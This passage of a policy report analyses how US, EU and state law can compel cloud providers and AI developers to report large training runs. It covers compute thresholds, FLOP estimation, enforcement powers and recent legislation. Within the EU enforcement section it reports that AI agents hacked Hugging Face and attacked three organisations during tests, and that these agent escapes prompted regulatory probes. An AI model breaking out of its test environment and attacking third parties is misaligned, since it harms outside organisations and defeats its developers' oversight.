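A large customer could also avoid being reported by dividing a training run among several providers. People did something similar when banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They made several smaller transactions instead, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime in itself. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, but warn that competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. It would be simpler for each provider to report at a lower threshold and let the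 government add up the reports.

The experience of banks also suggests that reporting duties need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, few banks complied with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### When the law bars a provider from reporting

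The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what cloud providers may tell the government. It applies to companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which describes renting out AI chips quite well. Such a company may not knowingly give a government agency the contents of a customer's files, or any record about the customer, unless the Act makes an exception. For customer records, the main exceptions are:

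- The customer consents.
- The provider must disclose the record to deliver the service or protect its own rights or property.
- The provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.
- The government uses one of the legal procedures in the Act.

A provider that merely suspects a customer of training a dangerous model usually cannot rely on any of these exceptions, because the model might never hurt anyone and the customer is paying its bills. The ban on disclosing records covers only disclosure to governments, so the provider may tell a private company about the customer's usage but may not tell the Commerce Department. The Act can protect foreign customers too. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that it protected an Indian citizen's emails stored in the United States.

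The procedure an agency must use depends on what it wants:

| Information | What the government generally needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses, length and type of service | A subpoena, including one from an agency if a statute authorises it |
| Other records, such as detailed usage logs | A court order, with specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation |
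| Contents, such as code, training data and model weights | A warrant |

Usage logs would be the most useful records to an AI regulator, but they are difficult for it to get. Training a large model is not a crime, so an agency that only wanted to know how much compute a customer had used might have no criminal investigation to cite. It could argue that a count of rented chips only describes the "type of service" and is available by subpoena, but that argument would probably not cover hourly records of power and traffic.

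The server's location matters less, because the 2018 CLOUD Act lets American law enforcement demand data from covered providers wherever they store it (Daskal, 2026, *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*). Investigators with the right order could obtain such a provider's logs even if it kept them in Norway.

The Stored Communications Act would have been a serious problem for the 2024 rule. The government can get most of the customer details in the proposed report by subpoena under the Act, but the rule would have made providers send them without one. The Act has no general exception for reports that a regulation requires. BIS could have pointed out that IEEPA expressly lets the president demand reports on the transactions it covers, and a provider could have answered that the Stored Communications Act is the more specific law. The safest solution would have been to make providers obtain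 customers' consent in their contracts.

Heim and colleagues cite cloud providers' existing duty to report child sexual abuse material to show that such duties are not new. But Congress wrote an exception into the Stored Communications Act to permit those reports, and the Act has no equivalent exception for training runs.

### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill to create such an exception, the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), on 30 June. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, published by Gottheimer's office, the bill would let providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. Doing so now carries legal risk, because the law generally prohibits providers from disclosing customers' content or records.

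Moolenaar described the bill differently in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026), saying that it will "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying users' identities. That description fits the January draft, which would have made checks compulsory, much better than it fits a bill that creates exceptions.

A voluntary system would help a provider that had already noticed something suspicious and wanted to report it, but it would give other providers no reason to look. Reporting a customer can cost a provider a contract worth many millions of dollars, and saying nothing would remain legal. The bill also covers only customers with ties to adversaries, so a provider still could not report its suspicions about a French or American developer. Even so, such an exception would help prepare for a compulsory scheme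 by removing part of the conflict between a duty to report and a ban on disclosure.

The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. Like the data-centre bills, it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

The Constitution is a smaller obstacle to the proposal than the Stored Communications Act. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling against price-fixing. The companies had objected that the commission was fishing for evidence of new violations, but the Court said an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's legal authority, the demand reasonably definite, and the information reasonably relevant.

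A request for the number of chips a customer rented would easily meet this standard if a statute authorised it. "Information on training practices", which the 2024 rule also required, is much vaguer, and a provider could reasonably have asked BIS what it meant.

*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is closer to the cloud rule because it concerned reports on customers, whereas the salt producers were reporting on themselves. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash payments. The Court upheld both duties, reasoning that keeping records did not in itself give the government access to them, and that banks reporting cash transactions were parties to those transactions, not outsiders spying on them. It also rejected the banks' complaint that the cost was unreasonable.

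A cloud provider is likewise a party to the rental, so the decision supports making it report the customer's name, the chips and the hours. The decision gives less support to mandatory reports on the training itself, which is the customer's own activity. Requiring a provider to report its customer's security breaches is more like requiring a bank to report how a customer spent withdrawn cash.

Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, voted with the majority but wrote that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. Lowering the threshold for cloud reports far enough to cover ordinary users would raise the same objection. At a threshold of 14 million chip-hours, nearly every customer reported would be a company, and courts give companies less privacy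 protection than individuals.

The law was also clearer for the banks, because Congress itself had ordered the record keeping and reports in the Bank Secrecy Act. The 2024 cloud rule relied on general emergency powers, and another statute seemed to prohibit part of what it required. Courts are likely to be more sympathetic to a reporting duty that Congress has written into law.

Los Angeles once required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it on the spot to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the register, and the ruling left it in place.

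The Court allows inspections with fewer safeguards in closely regulated industries, but said it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Cloud computing is unlikely to join them soon. An official demanding usage logs at a data centre would therefore need consent, a warrant, or a subpoena that the provider could challenge before paying a penalty. The justices noted that police who suspected someone would alter a hotel register could guard it while they waited for a ruling. An AI regulator could similarly ask for an order to preserve logs, and a few days' wait would matter little in a three-month training run.

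## The European Union's power to demand information from model developers

The European Union already has binding rules on reporting training compute, whereas the United States only proposed such rules in 2024. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers of the largest models to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, how much compute they use for training. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission supervises general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission's AI Office does this work.

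The Act's duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This is usually the developer, not the cloud company whose chips the developer rents. A company based outside the EU has the same duties if it offers its model in the EU, and must appoint a representative there.

### Two compute thresholds

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech, for example, is too narrow to count as general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

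Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold as technology improves. In April, Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update because the figure dates from 2023 and tens of models were about to pass it. The Commission had not committed to an update, but its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026).

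### Estimating compute from a model's design

The Commission expects developers to estimate their total before the main training run starts, since they have to plan the run and reserve chips by then anyway. They can calculate it from chips, time and utilisation, as in the earlier examples, or from the design of the model. For many large language models, the guidelines give this approximation for the second method:

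Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which developers divide text. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The system then works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

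6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the European threshold. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would complete the run in about 53 days at 40% utilisation.

The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take roughly 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and would not reach the threshold. An outsider who knew only the total number of parameters could overestimate the compute tenfold.

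The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so it avoids the ambiguity about formats in the American cluster threshold. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic and calculates its training compute from the chips it used must therefore use those chips' 8-bit speed.

### Which operations count

Unlike the 2024 US proposal, the European rules make clear that a developer must count the compute used in later stages of training along with that of the main run, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities.

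This includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. Developers must also count the computation used to generate material they discard. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters writes practice answers after its main training run, and the developer trains it further on the best tenth of them. Writing the answers requires only the first of the two steps above, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token.

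| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main run on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing 10 trillion tokens of answers | 2 × 10^11 × 10 × 10^12 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Further training on the best 1 trillion | 6 × 10^11 × 1 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.16 × 10^25 |

The model exceeds the threshold only because the discarded answers count toward the total, which would otherwise be 9.8 × 10^24.

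Developers can exclude the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers. They can also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. This exclusion could matter a great deal because a developer might train a very large model for internal use and release only a smaller one distilled from it, whose own total could be well below 10^25 FLOP.

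### When an estimate is near the threshold

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that margin gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it above the threshold. If an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

A developer that estimates its model's compute at above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, even if the true total may turn out lower. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must closely monitor the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the model crosses the threshold or is going to cross it. The developer must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty in its figures.

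The margin could delay some notices. A developer whose run will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could honestly estimate 9.3 × 10^24 at the start and not notify the Commission. As training went on, its records would show the error, and it would then have to notify. The Commission would have to trust the developer to keep checking its estimate.

### The notice and the documentation

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Under the guidelines, the notice should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer estimated it. The guidelines do not call for the location or owner of the chips, so the Commission might not learn from the notice which cloud provider has matching records.

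The European deadline is earlier than the proposed US deadline. The developer in the earlier example, which decided on 1 May to start a run on 1 June, would not have had to notify the US government until 15 July. If it knew on 1 May that the run would exceed 10^25 FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 May. Even if it put off the estimate until the day before the run, its notice would be due by 14 June. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to start the run.

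A developer can argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for example because it is much less capable than the leading models. The developer must prove this, and must still meet the duties for systemic-risk models while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures do not help its case, since the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

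Article 53 also requires developers of smaller general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex to the Act lists the required contents, which include training compute and training time. The Commission can therefore request the compute figure for a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even though its developer never had to send a notice. Models released under free and open-source licences can be exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

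### Powers in force since August 2026

Before August 2026, the AI Office could only deal with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It now has powers it can use in sequence.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What this could establish about compute |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the developer | The estimate and the records behind it |
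| 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so | The number of parameters, if officials see the weights |
| 93 | Require compliance or safety measures; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Nothing directly |
| 101 | Impose a fine | Nothing directly |

Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer is complying. That wording is broad enough to include the contracts, invoices and usage logs behind a compute estimate, at least where the Commission has reason to doubt the figure.

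Article 92, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets the Commission evaluate a model if the information it has obtained "is insufficient", or to investigate systemic risks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, it can demand access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

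These powers are much better suited to testing what a model can do than to checking how much compute its training took. With the weights, officials could count the parameters exactly, but they would need the developer's records for the other number in the formula, the number of training tokens. None of these articles expressly lets officials enter a data centre to count chips.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, "whichever is higher", according to the text of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Developers can also be fined for giving false or incomplete answers.

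Before it can fine a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow the developer at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, for example by temporarily keeping a model off the market.

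### Why the powers do not reach a cloud provider

A cloud provider that only supplies the chips for a training run has no duty under these articles to report the run. It is not the model's provider, because it has not developed the model or placed it on the market under its own name. Article 91 allows requests to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" (European Commission, *Article 91*). The 2026 regulation mentions hosting infrastructure, but it also requires the developer to arrange the access.

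Some cloud companies also develop models. The Commission can request information from Google about Gemini, but it can't use that request to obtain Google's records of the chips Anthropic rents from it, because the Commission doesn't need those records to assess Google's compliance. Likewise, if SpaceX offers Grok 5 in Europe, the Commission could ask it about the compute used for that model, but not about Anthropic's use of the same site.

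The Commission can obtain some of a cloud provider's records indirectly, by asking the developer for its copies of the provider's invoices. If the developer rented from three companies and disclosed only two, the invoices would be genuine but would understate the total. A cloud provider could volunteer its own records, though it might be reluctant to do so if the developer is an important customer. The EU's energy database would not reveal the missing supplier because it does not list customers.

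### A developer that never notifies

If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the legal test, not from the date of the decision.

The Commission first has to find out about the model, which should be fairly easy once it is on sale in Europe, because anyone can see that it exists and test how capable it is. The Commission could begin with the 22 models for which Epoch AI could not rule out training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and ask each developer for its documentation. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a suspicious model, and companies that build products on a model can complain. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

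An unreleased model is much harder to find. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The guidelines still call for notice before training, but this makes most sense for a developer that intends to release its model in Europe. A developer that plans to use the model only internally, or to sell it only outside Europe, can argue that it is not a provider. Both American proposals would have covered such a training run if it met their other conditions, because neither depended on release.

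### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the news by the 26th.

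Some requests concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Other requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

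Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which left some doubt about whether companies had to reply. Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a false answer, according to Mondaq. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish between simple and binding requests, and Euractiv reported that the companies were legally obliged to answer. If a company did not answer, the Commission could send a second request, and the company would then risk a fine.

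Neither Euractiv nor Mondaq mentions any question about training compute. Mätzler comes closest, writing that the letters showed the AI Office expected developers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. That check normally starts with a FLOP count, but that does not show that the AI Office asked to see the calculation.

The Commission has since concentrated on security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials cited in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict or even recall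 models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had received the companies' incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The press is less likely to expose an undeclared training run than an incident that harms another company, because the training run usually has no victim who can speak up.

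The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying only on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let it check claims about a model's behaviour, but not about the compute used to train it. Several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about compute.

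By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any model developer under the Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it planned to open them against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The agent escapes happened during internal research, which the Act partly exempts, but Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, the Commission would also have a better argument for asking about models still in training.

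## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The European Commission can question developers but not the cloud companies that rent them chips. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated both, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The AI safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted since then apply only to developers.

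### California's vetoed duty on cluster operators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster much as the 2023 federal order did, but without requiring all the machines to be at one site. A cluster's operator would have needed written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a "covered model". Such a model took more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these procedures as "know your customer" requirements. The operator would have had to:

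- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- verify the details and repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute again;
- keep the IP addresses and times of the customer's access;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
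- be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

The duty covered American customers, whom the federal proposal for customer checks excluded. It did not require regular reports, so the attorney general would have had to request the records. By requesting them from every cluster operator, the state could have listed probable frontier developers without relying on the developers' own statements. The records would have been less useful for measuring a training run, because the bill did not expressly require operators to log chip-hours.

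The definitions would have left out some large runs. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples was too slow to count, as it was under the federal order. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million in 16-bit arithmetic but only about $70 million in 8-bit. An 8-bit run would therefore not have met the cost condition until it reached about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and any fall in cloud prices would have raised that figure.

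The bill also set no period over which an operator had to add up a customer's use. Over about 19 months, a customer renting 5,000 H100s would use enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations, even if it only ran a finished model for its users. Whether an operator questioned that customer might have depended on how strict the operator was.

The maximum civil penalty for an operator was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. The rental bill for the 16-bit run would be 2,800 times the maximum for a first violation, so an operator worried about losing the customer might have preferred to risk the fine. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the operator to comply, which would probably have been more effective.

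In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by their cost and training compute without regard to how people used them. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection is reasonable when applied to the bill's safety duties for developers, but weaker when applied to its checks on cloud customers, because cloud operators know more about a customer's compute than about the model's purpose.

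The Stored Communications Act would have been a more direct obstacle to the customer checks, because it covers disclosures to state as well as federal agencies. Even with a subpoena, the attorney general might not have obtained the operator's notes on what customers planned to train.

### What California enacted in 2025

On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law imposes no duties on cluster operators and has no cost condition.

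A "frontier developer" under SB 53 is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using or intending to use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later stages, whereas the 2024 federal proposal had left unclear whether to count them. Because the developer itself must have used or planned to use that much compute, a company that makes small changes to someone else's model does not become a frontier developer. The definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which European developers usually have to count.

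Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. They must also, normally every three months, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

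All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a short report when they release a new model, on matters such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

Developers do not have to state in any of these documents how much compute they used. Each company works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and the state does not see the calculation. Suppose a developer estimates a run at 9 × 10^25 operations when the true figure is 1.2 × 10^26. In Europe it would have to document its assumptions and track the total during training. SB 53 requires neither, and its ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and the developer's framework but not the size of a training run.

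By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider their "external verifiability", so that someone other than the developer can check who is covered. The department could recommend reports from cloud companies for this purpose, but the legislature would have to pass another law to require them.

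### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The original also had a training-cost threshold of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, follows California's definitions.

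Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require yearly independent audits.

All three laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and none requires a developer to report its compute. The table draws on the statutes for California and New York. For Illinois, the dates and main penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the enacted law. The other Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text that predates final passage.

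| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
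| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty in court | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Penalty for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

In each state, the larger penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the attorney general must sue to obtain them. A start-up with little revenue could raise $140 million, train a model with 10^26 operations and become a frontier developer. It would have to report critical incidents, but the main penalty clauses would not apply if it failed to report them.

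### Finding a developer that does not declare itself

Even when a model is on the market, a state would struggle to prove that the model exceeded the compute threshold, because public estimates can be as uncertain as Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5. An attorney general could cite such an estimate as a reason to ask questions, but would need the developer's records to win a case. The revenue condition is much easier to check, at least for companies that publish their accounts.

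None of the three texts expressly empowers a state office to demand compute records or inspect a data centre. The attorney general would have to use investigative powers from other laws, or sue and obtain the records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The developer's own cloud invoices would be the obvious documents to request. The Stored Communications Act would make the cloud company's detailed usage logs hard to get, because investigations into breaches of these laws would normally be civil, not criminal.

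Employees might report an undeclared run. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of safety incidents when they report violations, and the Illinois text has a similar rule. The engineers who know how many chips a run used may not be among those staff, though California's general whistleblower law can still protect them. New York's act has no whistleblower section of its own.

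As in Europe, an unreleased model is the hardest to find. In California, a large developer that used one internally would have to send summaries of any assessment of the risks, but an official who did not know about the model would have no reason to expect them. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model that a company trained and used entirely in Texas.

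### What registration adds

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the new office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three people officials can contact. It must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, or at least 50% if the company is publicly traded.

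In New York, the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Rivals, journalists and researchers could compare this list with the models on the market and ask why a well-known developer was missing. California keeps no register, so nobody can make that comparison there. But the New York list need not include models, so a registered company could omit a model from its other filings without anyone noticing from the list.

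The fine of $1,000 a day for not registering comes to $365,000 a year, which a company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford. But the office can impose it after a hearing, without going to court. The same fine applies to a company that gives false information in its statement and does not correct it.

Regulators would learn far more from registration if it covered compute. The act lets the office decide what information the statement must contain and consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could probably ask each company, without a new law, to list its models above 10^26 operations, the compute used for each and the cloud companies that supplied it. Officials would then know which suppliers' invoices to request. A developer might object that the office had exceeded its powers, since the act's examples of additional information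 concern incidents and safety plans.

The engrossed text of the Illinois bill copies most of New York's registration system, including the public list and the daily fine, but requires companies to renew their statements every year.

### What independent audits add

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the engrossed text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer can make auditors read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

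The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any important departures from them and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. Failing to have an audit carries the same penalties as failing to publish a safety framework.

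An audit could reveal that a registered developer has left out a model because of a mistake about its compute. To check that the safety framework applies to all the company's frontier models, an auditor would need to know which models qualify, and could ask to see the FLOP calculations for those near the threshold. The text does not specifically require auditors to review these calculations or compare them with cloud companies' records, so a less careful auditor might accept the developer's list.

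The audit is little help against a developer that has not declared itself, because developers choose and hire their own auditors. A company that believes, or pretends to believe, that its largest run stayed below 10^26 operations will not hire one.

### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on frontier AI, but President Trump cannot do so by order alone. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in December 2025 he ordered the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* says the administration had failed to get pre-emption into two bills that year. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over Trump's order.

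Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models but let them keep general laws and regulate models already in use, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that the ban would have lasted three years and that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft.

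The two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says coverage depends on substantial spending on AI research and development. Spending is easier to check than FLOP because companies record it in their accounts, but it does not show how much went into any one training run.

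The legislative tracker BillTrack50 summarises the bill as overriding state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. If that includes existing laws, the bill would override most of what the three states have enacted. It might not stop a state from reviving SB 1047's customer checks, since those applied to cluster operators rather than developers.

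Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal audits, and New York could probably add compute to its registration form. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

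Congress had not passed either version by 1 December 2026, and H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Those majorities could help Trahan's version, but they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override Trump if he vetoes a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes first.

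## The November 2026 US export rule on renting chips abroad

While Congress argued over pre-emption, BIS used its existing export controls to issue a binding rule on rented compute. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it even while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that they know rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies.

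### How barred companies could rent chips

BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operates (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not buy the chips either. But an unrelated company in Singapore or Malaysia could buy them, install them in a data centre and rent them out over the internet. A developer in Beijing could send its code and data to Malaysia, train a model there and download the finished weights.

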